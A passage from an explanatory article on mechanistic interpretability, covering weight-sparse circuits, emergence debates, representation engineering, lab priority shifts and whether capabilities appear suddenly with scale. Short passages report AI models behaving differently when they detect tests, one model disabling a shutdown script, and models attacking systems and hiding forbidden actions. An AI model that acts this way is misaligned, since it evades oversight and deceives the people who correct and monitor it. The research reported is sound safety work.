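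In another test, each sentence contained two names and the correct pronoun matched the first. The names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not fit the second name. The full model was right on 81% of sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it was not mainly using this shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits got almost all of these sentences wrong.

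Drori blames the pruning program and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, and suspects that this made the circuits less faithful. The results therefore don't prove that the original circuits are wrong. They still show that small size and good performance are not enough to establish that a circuit is right.

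In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights without first pruning a circuit. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For the rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else instead could recover at most 25%.

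On new text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% of those from Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make the network itself easier to understand. But these rules describe only when a weight matters, and most of the nonzero weights sampled from the sparse models still had no adequate rule.

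### The cost, and whether it falls with scale

If the total number of weights stays the same, making more of them zero shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed made models both more capable and easier to interpret. However, they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3 has thousands of times as many.

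Computation is an even greater obstacle, because a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Most of an AI chip's computing power comes from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs only about 60 trillion. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip cannot use the faster circuits efficiently. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even special hardware could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones.

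They conclude that weight-sparse models will probably never match the leading models. In an online comment, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train an interpretable model a drawback of the approach, but one the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. No leading developer has announced a weight-sparse frontier model, and Barez and colleagues still list scalability among the method's main limitations. The sceptics are right that nobody has yet shown how to keep a model this readable as its capabilities grow.

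### Explaining an existing model with a readable one

A sparse model might still help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before each attention or MLP step. During training, they also ran hybrids in which one model computed the early steps and the other computed the rest. They adjusted the sparse model so that the hybrids' outputs nearly matched the dense model's.

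To test the bridges, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single", translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a signal for lines that should end in a colon, such as "while True". This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

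Both tests used the same dense model, which had only four layers. The tests suggest that the sparse and dense models represent these properties in corresponding ways, but not that the models go through the same steps. Rudin's objection also applies, because the sparse model is a second model that stands in for a black box and may differ from it in cases that nobody has checked.

A less ambitious method is to make an existing model somewhat easier to read. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and colleagues, who trained a finished language model further so that each attention head attended to only a few tokens. Its performance stayed close to the original's, and its attribution graphs became easier to analyse because fewer components connected one feature to another. The MLPs, however, were no simpler.

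Gao and colleagues also suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusal. That would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model can do, and might still provide evidence about whether the model is safe.

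## The view that a complete mechanism is the wrong goal

Gao and colleagues would settle for a partial explanation because a complete one would take too many resources. Other researchers would not aim for a complete explanation even if resources were not a constraint. Some think a capability is a property of the whole network and is best understood at a higher level than neurons and circuits. Others accept reverse engineering in principle but think it has achieved too little and that partial understanding already solves important problems.

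### Emergence in physics and philosophy

The slogan for higher-level description, "More Is Different", is the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything consists of particles that obey the laws of physics, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out how large collections of particles behave. For example, the laws that govern atoms favour no direction in space, yet the atoms of a crystal line up along particular axes. Physicists describe the crystal with concepts such as stiffness, which don't apply to a single atom.

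Philosophers call a property weakly emergent if it follows from a system's parts and the rules that govern them, but nobody can in practice derive it without simulating the whole system. They call it strongly emergent if even a perfect reasoner who knew everything about the parts could not derive it. The abilities of language models are at most weakly emergent, since anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can calculate the model's probability for every possible next token.

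In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) seems to claim more, writing that nobody can derive a network's abilities analytically from the activity of its neurons. But Havlík also calls a trained network with fixed weights deterministic, and the obstacles in the paper are practical. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 affected training as much as redrawing all of them. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could calculate a particular network's weights before training it, but researchers can still study the finished network, whose weights no longer change.

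### A complex-systems account of language models

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) turn Anderson's idea into the standard that Berti and colleagues adopted. Under this standard, a system has an emergent property only if a simpler description can predict what the system will do. A drop of water contains more than 10²¹ molecules, each with its own position and momentum, but engineers can use a few bulk quantities, such as pressure, to predict how water flows. Scientists call this kind of simplification coarse-graining. Someone who knows the bulk quantities can predict the flow almost as well as someone who also knows what individual molecules are doing.

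The standard does not require a sudden change. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

- Scaling: adding more components produces a new internal organisation.
- Criticality: the system reorganises abruptly, as water does when it freezes.
- Compression: the system itself uses compressed representations.
- Novel bases: the system develops a new internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities.
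- Generalisation: abilities acquired on one task help with different ones.

By these conditions, the small network that learned addition modulo 113 is a better candidate for emergence than GPT-3's jump in addition scores. Nanda and colleagues found a new alphabet inside the network (the cosines and sines of a few angles) and a short formula that predicts most of its output.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two ways order can arise. In "knowledge-out" emergence, it comes from simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules, as in a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system absorbs structure from a complicated environment, as organisms, economies and language models do. Training adjusts every weight of a language model individually, so orderly behaviour may only reflect order in the data. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence about the local mechanisms as well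 as the large-scale property.

They apply this requirement to double descent, a pattern in which a network's loss on test data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. They reject it as evidence of emergence because simple statistical methods such as linear regression show the same pattern. They are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistics of an image network's weights change qualitatively at the peak of the curve. This finding concerns the network's internal organisation as well as its loss.

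On this view, an emergent capability does not make a system intelligent. A calculator has many efficient procedures but cannot adapt any of them to a new kind of problem, whereas a good mathematician explains many things with a few ideas. Krakauer and colleagues think that language models have at best shown emergent capability. AI systems have since proved theorems, which makes the comparison with calculators less persuasive. But the distinction depends on how few ideas a system needs to reach its results, so a proof alone cannot show whether the system is intelligent.

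### The compression argument

If a capability is emergent in this sense, a short description of it exists. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can find a short description of a whole model. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, they argue that reverse engineers want an account of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to hold in mind, and that these two goals are incompatible. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth as much. Like Rudin, they reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably replace the model with something far smaller.

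*The Limits of AI Explainability* supports part of this argument with a theorem. The paper, published in 2025, measures a model *f* by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*f*), the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as *f* for every input. For any explanation *g*,

if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*), then *g* and *f* disagree on at least one input

*g* must differ from *f* on at least one input. Otherwise, the program for *g* would also be a program for *f*, and it would be shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

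But *K*(*f*) can be much smaller than the file of weights. A program that adds is shorter than a table of all two-digit sums, and a network might use many thousands of weights to do what that program does. Olah and colleagues' short description of the curve-detecting circuit is a real example. The size of the file is therefore only an upper limit on the length of the shortest exact description.

Someone might reply that text about a complicated world cannot be predicted well by anything simple. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that this does not follow in general. Let *C* be the length of the shortest description of the process that generates the data. For any small number ε and any whole number *n*, there are a process and a model such that

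model's loss − lowest possible loss < ε  and  length of a completely faithful explanation < *C* − *n*

A model can predict almost as well as possible while ignoring complicated details that hardly affect its average loss. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and real language models may not be among them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better argument about rare cases. They think that much of a model's complexity deals with situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that dangerous failures often occur in these situations. A summary of the model's usual behaviour would leave these situations out. This is a serious objection to explanations that only describe a general tendency, but it is less serious for those that identify a procedure, because researchers can use a procedure to predict what the model will do in untested cases. Gao and colleagues, for example, found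 that their sparse model counted brackets by taking an average, so they could predict that it would fail on long lists.

The essay also points out that people often cannot explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next. Michael Polanyi put it as "we know more than we can tell". This is a reason to distrust a model's explanations of itself, but researchers who examine activations do not rely on those explanations. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that these researchers are assuming a network's processing has steps people can understand. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, which makes the assumption more plausible for some parts of a network.

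### Representation engineering

Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study AI models in the same way. They recommend representation engineering, which deals with patterns of activity across many neurons. In a simple version, researchers write two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

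*v* = average activations with the property − average activations without it

To find out how strongly a new prompt evokes the property, they multiply each of its activations *h* by the corresponding number in *v* and add up the results. To strengthen or weaken the property, they change the activations while the model is running:

new *h* = *h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose average activations are (4, 1) on prompts that describe a test and (1, 2) on ordinary prompts. Then *v* is (3, −1). The total is 11 for the average test prompt and 1 for the average ordinary one. A new prompt with activations (4, 2) has a total of 10, so the model probably represents it as a test. Subtracting *v* changes the activations to (1, 3) and the total to 0.

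Anthropic used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests before its release, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This simple method corrected a misleading safety result. The exact rate is less certain, because the direction may also reflect other differences between the two sets of prompts, and the subtraction only partly suppressed the awareness.

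Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. However, when Yin and Steinhardt removed function-vector heads, the models became much worse at learning from examples in the prompt.

Finding a direction for a property also explains less than finding the procedure that computes it. Researchers might compare sums that require a carry with sums that don't, find a direction for "carry the one", and change the tens digit of an answer by subtracting that direction. This would be good evidence that the model represents the carry, but it wouldn't show how the model computes from 6 and 9 that a carry is needed. To learn that, they would have to trace what produces that representation, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the "Texas" features. The two approaches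 therefore share some methods, although their aims differ.

The compression argument also applies to representation engineering. A direction consists of a few thousand numbers, far fewer than the model has weights, and it too may fail in rare cases. Defenders of representation engineering can answer that they test whether a direction works and don't need it to be complete, and reverse engineers who describe a single circuit can give the same answer.

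### Logging beliefs and goals

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes describing models in the terms people use for one another. We explain why someone took an umbrella by saying they believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a proposition, a claim such as "it will rain" that can be true or false.

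Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpreting a model requires knowing both which propositions it represents and its attitude toward them. A list of active concepts leaves the proposition unclear, because "kill" and "humans" are both active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters because a model that represents a war may believe that one has begun or may have it as a goal.

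Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* reproduces a simplified log for a chess program. In the log, the program has the goal of winning, judges with probability 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal and makes it. A complete log is impossible because a system could have infinitely many attitudes, but a partial log could cover those active at a given moment. The activations carry these active attitudes, and the weights store inactive ones, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France.

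The project continues one that philosophers began in the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis asked how to work them out from all the physical facts about a person. For an AI system, Chalmers substitutes the computational facts, which are its architecture, weights, activations and behaviour. The project requires a theory of what makes an activation stand for one thing rather than another. Chalmers considers two conditions: that the activation reliably occurs with the thing it represents, and that the system uses it appropriately. These resemble the tests that the "Texas" features passed.

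Because the word "belief" may seem to presuppose a mind, Chalmers uses looser concepts that apply even to a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. It is still unclear whether such concepts describe language models accurately. According to The Decoder, existing methods recover mainly attitudes that resemble beliefs, and only in narrow cases.

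A newer method comes closer to a log. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and other methods confirmed these findings. Such confirmation is needed because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so a fluent description of what a model believes could be wrong.

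A reliable log of an agent's attitudes would be a very useful explanation when the agent does something unexpected. If a model adds two numbers, the log might record its judgements that the answer is near 90 and ends in 5, but it would not explain how the model reached them. Chalmers therefore also proposes mechanism logs, which would record the processes that cause each attitude.

### Whether levels of explanation answer the argument

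Higher-level descriptions compete with circuit-level ones only if just one of them can be the real explanation. In *Vision* (1982), the vision researcher David Marr argued that fully understanding a system requires describing its task, its procedure and its physical parts. He used a cash register as an example. At the computational level, it adds prices, and a theory explains why addition is the right operation. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in a certain notation and follows a procedure, such as adding the units first and carrying the one. At the implementation level, wheels or transistors carry out the procedure. Several procedures can do the same task, and each can run on different kinds of hardware.

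Researchers have described the grokking network at all three levels. It computes addition modulo 113, it does so by rotating angles, and particular attention heads and neurons combine the cosines and sines. None of these descriptions makes another unnecessary.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make a similar point about mechanisms. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a larger mechanism, or ask how the neuron fires and find a smaller mechanism of ion channels. Neither mechanism is more real than the other, and the best level depends on what the researcher wants to know. Williams and colleagues therefore reject the accusation, which they attribute to Hendrycks and Hiscott, that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist.

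They also mention causal abstraction, a theory that specifies when a simple procedure correctly describes a complicated network. Researchers match each variable in the procedure to a pattern of activations. They then change a variable in the procedure and the matching pattern in the network, and check whether both give the same new answer. For the question about Dallas, the simple procedure is

state = state containing the city; answer = capital of the state

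Changing the state to California changes the procedure's answer to Sacramento. Claude 3.5 Haiku also answered Sacramento when Lindsey and colleagues swapped the corresponding features. The match between the procedure and the model can also be partial, as in Baeumel and colleagues' digit swaps.

This answers much of the compression argument. Nobody has to hold a whole model in mind at once, just as no programmer remembers every line of an operating system. A programmer knows what each part does and reads the details of one part when something goes wrong. A complete account of a model could likewise be a large reference work that people consult a few pages at a time. This requires the network to divide into parts that people can understand more or less separately, which Marr's levels do not guarantee.

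They do not remove the problem of rare cases either. By the theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, any description simpler than the model's shortest exact one is wrong somewhere. Causal abstraction measures errors only for the inputs and changes that researchers try. The compression argument therefore gives convincing reason not to expect a short account that is correct about everything a large model does, but little reason to stop looking for the mechanism of a particular capability.

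### Google DeepMind's change of course

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering for more practical reasons. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and was first author of the grokking study, gave three reasons with Engels and other colleagues in a December 2025 post. First, models have become capable enough that researchers can now study experimentally questions that used to be speculative. Second, the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, both its own and other people's. Third, most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters, that of large models reasoning at length and acting in complex environments.

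The team's main complaint about complete reverse engineering is that researchers could not tell whether they were making progress. It does not claim that the goal is impossible. In 2024 the team worked on sparse autoencoders and improved scores such as the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered. The team now chooses a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then a proxy task, which is a measurable problem on today's models that indicates progress towards that goal. In one such task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. A proxy can also mislead, since a lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it is about to lie could do well on a test but miss real deception.

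The team also tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems on a computer and learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down came first, it always complied.

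The team changed the prompt and got the predicted result, which is a proper causal test and required no access to the model's internals. They learned which instruction led to the behaviour, but not how the network weighed the two goals against each other, which a reverse engineer would also want to know.

### Anthropic's shift

Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026. The interpretability team's main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

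Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than disappointment. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to establish what led a model to act as it did. Lindsey's team also expects models' outputs and written reasoning to reveal less of their thinking as the models become more capable. In that case, the method that worked in the Gemini shutdown case would become less reliable, and researchers would have to monitor activations directly. Both teams favour working towards practical results, but Anthropic's reasons make access to the model's internals more important.

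### What the two teams count as basic science

Both teams still do research with no immediate application. At Google DeepMind, researchers follow their curiosity in exploratory projects, preferably in settings that resemble future systems, such as the records of a leading model's training. The team aims to see within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. Researchers then have to show that their findings enable something measurable, even if only a prediction that could have turned out false. Nanda, Engels and colleagues agree that part of the field should pursue basic science without such constraints, and say that their team disagrees about how large that part should be.

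Anthropic's team lists among its current directions the basic science of model cognition and generalisation, including how training on some situations shapes a model's behaviour in others. One of its tools is the Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect of small changes in the activations to read out concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest data and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Such a tool could show that a model represents Texas as an intermediate step towards the answer "Austin", without tracing the circuit that connects the two.

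Critics fear that practical targets will displace the pursuit of understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that if researchers judge work on model internals against methods that need fewer resources on practical tasks, only work that outperforms those methods will survive, whether or not it explains anything. Nanda and colleagues expect curiosity-driven work to be over-represented relative to its value because many researchers find it the most appealing. They think more researchers should probably move towards practical problems.

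The study of grokking is a good test of this disagreement. Its network was tiny and had no practical use, and the DeepMind post now sets a higher standard for projects on such toy models because their quirks may not carry over to leading models. Yet the study provided some of the best evidence that an ability can develop inside a network long before test scores improve. Researchers who want warning of dangerous capabilities have a practical reason to find out whether the same happens in large models. The project might therefore have met the higher standard, but only if the researchers behind it had seen that connection in advance.

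## Do capabilities appear suddenly, and can their arrival be predicted?

Abilities such as addition can improve abruptly between two sizes of GPT-3. Some of these jumps may come from how researchers score the answers rather than from a sudden change inside the network. If so, the underlying improvement is gradual, and anyone who measured the right quantity in smaller models could predict the ability.

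### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the smooth fall of average loss as models grow, which means that the probability *p* of getting the next token right rises smoothly too. Suppose that an answer has *L* tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ *p*^*L*

average number of wrong tokens ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

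For an answer of five tokens, the two measures give quite different impressions of the same models:

| Chance that one token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

A model that gets half the tokens right looks almost incapable if only fully correct answers count. Small tests exaggerate the effect. If the probability *p* of getting each token right is 0.2, the model gets about one five-token answer in 3,000 fully right, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 questions.

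The tokens of a sum are not independent, because one missed carry can make several digits wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this but argue that treating the tokens as independent reproduces the reported curves well enough. They tested the approximation on four models in the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to make it correct, scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but asked more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

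Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five showed any emergent abilities. Most of the claimed cases came from exact matching and from a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise. Under that grade, a model that raises its probability for the right option from 30% to 36% can go from zero to full marks on a question. The Brier score avoids this by using the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to LaMDA, a Google model, the jumps disappeared. They also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image networks whose errors fell smoothly, by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen limit.

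This is convincing evidence that scoring produced many of the jumps on the 2022 lists, but it does not rule out real ones. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. A strict score is also sometimes the right one, since a bookkeeper, for example, can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the results people care about are often all-or-nothing.

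### Thresholds that remain under a smooth score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested their checkpoints on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the scores against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores regardless of size, which helps explain why a well-trained small model can have an ability that a larger one lacks.

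On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the right token. These four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (school maths problems). Du and colleagues also measured performance on MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and the probability of the correct option, and both measures stayed flat until the same threshold. Snell and colleagues also found a threshold with a probability-based score, on MMLU and on a test of everyday knowledge.

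The choice of metric therefore cannot explain every case. But scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so these curves are better evidence that capabilities are hard to predict than that they appear suddenly. Someone who had only the models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen no improvement on MMLU and had no reason to expect any. The 2.2 threshold does not carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens.

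### Luck in training

Most scaling curves show one training run at each model size, so they cannot separate the effects of size and chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

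As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. If 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a researcher who trains one network of each size has a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like emergence. The researcher also has a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4) of seeing the ability disappear at the larger size.

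Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which varies continuously, so the clusters do not come from strict scoring. Size did have one abrupt effect. No network could handle longer numbers until it had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer when they varied the width. At that size, a cluster of successful runs appeared at once, although most runs still failed. The smallest size at which an ability is possible may therefore be well below the size at which researchers first notice it.

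Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones. They made 80 such copies for each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, then trained each copy further on its mixture. In the version with half a billion parameters, nearly all copies scored close to zero when 5% of the data were MMLU questions. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero and the others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all copies did about as well as guessing or better. In the version with 1.5 billion parameters, all copies reached that level at 10%.

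Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the copies near zero were not answering in the required format. The experiment is mainly about learning the format of a multiple-choice test, and learning the format may also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU. The 80 copies also shared most of their starting weights, so they are less independent than separate training runs. Barez and colleagues cite a study by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages in runs with different seeds, though some runs differed substantially. It is therefore unclear how much luck matters in the largest models.

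Even so, the clusters suggest that something inside a network needs explaining. If two networks have the same size and data but only one can add longer numbers, neither size nor the scoring method accounts for the difference.

### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for that difference in Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. The study uses five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Every run has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

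In one task, the prompt contains a string that ends in 9, followed by the same string without its last token. The model succeeds if it rates 9 as the most likely next token. Some of the smaller models never succeeded with certain seeds, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Runs succeeded at different points in training, with larger models succeeding earlier on average. The probability of the right token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

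To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues used a form of activation patching. The output of an attention head is a product *SV*. *S* is the attention pattern and *V* is the information available at each position. The researchers ran the last checkpoint before the jump but gave one head the pattern *S*′ from the checkpoint just after it, so that the head produced

*S*′*V*  (pattern from after the jump, information from before it)

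They did this for every head separately and picked the 16 whose new patterns most changed the probability of the right token. They left out heads that were only starting to attend to the first token of the prompt, as heads often do when they have no useful effect on the output. Patching these 16 heads together recovered most of the ability, but patching a single head was not enough. In the repetition task, for example, the model needed both of the heads that make up an induction circuit.

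Everything else, including the MLPs and the information in *V*, came from a checkpoint that could not do the task. The result shows that these parts were already nearly good enough for it, and that the checkpoint lacked the right routing of information between positions.

The same method worked on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying who receives something in a sentence about two people. In the last task, one head at the end of the sentence attended strongly to "John" before the jump and mostly to "Mary", the correct answer, afterwards.

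These results warrant caution. The researchers chose the heads by their effect on a particular prompt and then measured their combined effect on the same prompt, so a test on new prompts would be more convincing. In the largest model, two prompts for the repetition task shared on average 6 of their 16 heads. Chance would give one or two, so there is a common mechanism, but much of each explanation is specific to its prompt. The jumps also came at different times for different prompts. A change between two checkpoints may take hundreds of steps, so it could be the kind of gradual growth that Singh and colleagues found in induction circuits.

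### A task with a known attention pattern

Patching shows that attention patterns held the model back, but not why the model took so long to learn them. Ordinary language has no single correct attention pattern to compare with, so Baherwani and colleagues designed a task that does. A small transformer reads 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three particular input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. For instance:

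output bit 5 = (input bit 2 + input bit 7 + input bit 11) mod 2

Each output bit has its own three positions, which stay the same throughout training. Once the network attends to the right positions, the sum is easy to compute. Before that, finding only some of them barely helps, because knowing two of the three bits still gives only a 50% chance of guessing the answer.

The loss stayed level for long periods, then dropped suddenly each time the network learned one more output bit. At one drop that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the correct positions for that bit. Networks with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

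Baherwani and colleagues then raised the attention scores at the correct positions throughout training. The long waits disappeared, and the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, in which each output depended on eight bits, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while training with the raised scores finished in under 1,000. Unlike the Pythia experiments, these results provide evidence that finding the pattern causes the delay, in a setting where the correct pattern is known.

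They could also vary the task's difficulty. With 8 input bits, networks could learn any version. With 16, networks struggled most when each output depended on about half the bits. With 32, they almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. This is probably partly because of how many sets of bits the output could depend on. There are 70 ways to pick 4 bits out of 8, 12,870 ways to pick 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to pick 16 out of 32.

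Networks with more attention heads learned faster. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a pattern separately, so having more heads raises the chance that one will find it. This could explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably. Adding layers made the parity task harder, so the benefit doesn't come from size in general. The difficulty also depends on the architecture. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed learned mixing of positions, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer, though it did worse on another artificial task.

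The correct positions in these tasks never change, whereas an induction head has to find the right position from the content of the text, which may be learned differently. The language models in the study all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the abilities were elementary. The researchers themselves say it is an open question whether a large model learns to plan an experiment in a similar way.

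### Smooth curves made of small jumps

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) offers an explanation of how average loss can fall smoothly even if abilities arrive in jumps. It proposes that networks learn many separate skills, called quanta, each of them abruptly. Some skills are useful all the time and others hardly ever, and the small jumps add up to a smooth curve.

Suppose that the *k*-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², and that a network learns the common skills first. After it has learned *n* of them, the loss it could still avoid is proportional to

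1/(*n* + 1)² + 1/(*n* + 2)² + 1/(*n* + 3)² + … ≈ 1/*n*

Learning ten times as many skills reduces this loss to about a tenth, which is the kind of smooth power law that developers observe. Learning the hundredth skill removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, but a test of that skill alone would show a jump.

Some evidence supports the idea. Michaud and colleagues found groups of skills inside a small language model, and how often the model used them roughly followed a power law, though they call this measurement quite imprecise. One of the skills was continuing numbered lists, which Baherwani and colleagues later saw appear suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, a method that groups training examples by how their individual losses change. It finds concepts that models learn abruptly even when the overall loss curve shows no sudden change.

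But Michaud and colleagues say it might be simpler to regard most progress in language models as smooth at every level. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law for skills from other assumptions, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantisation model accurately predicts how loss depends on the size of a network but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training. The quantisation model is a good answer to the claim that smooth loss rules out sudden abilities, but it is less well established as a description of how large language models learn.

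If the quantization hypothesis is right, understanding a network would mean listing its quanta, the discrete skills it has learned, and explaining each one. Developers could also forecast a model's total loss very well and still not know which skill it will learn next.

### Predicting a threshold from weaker models

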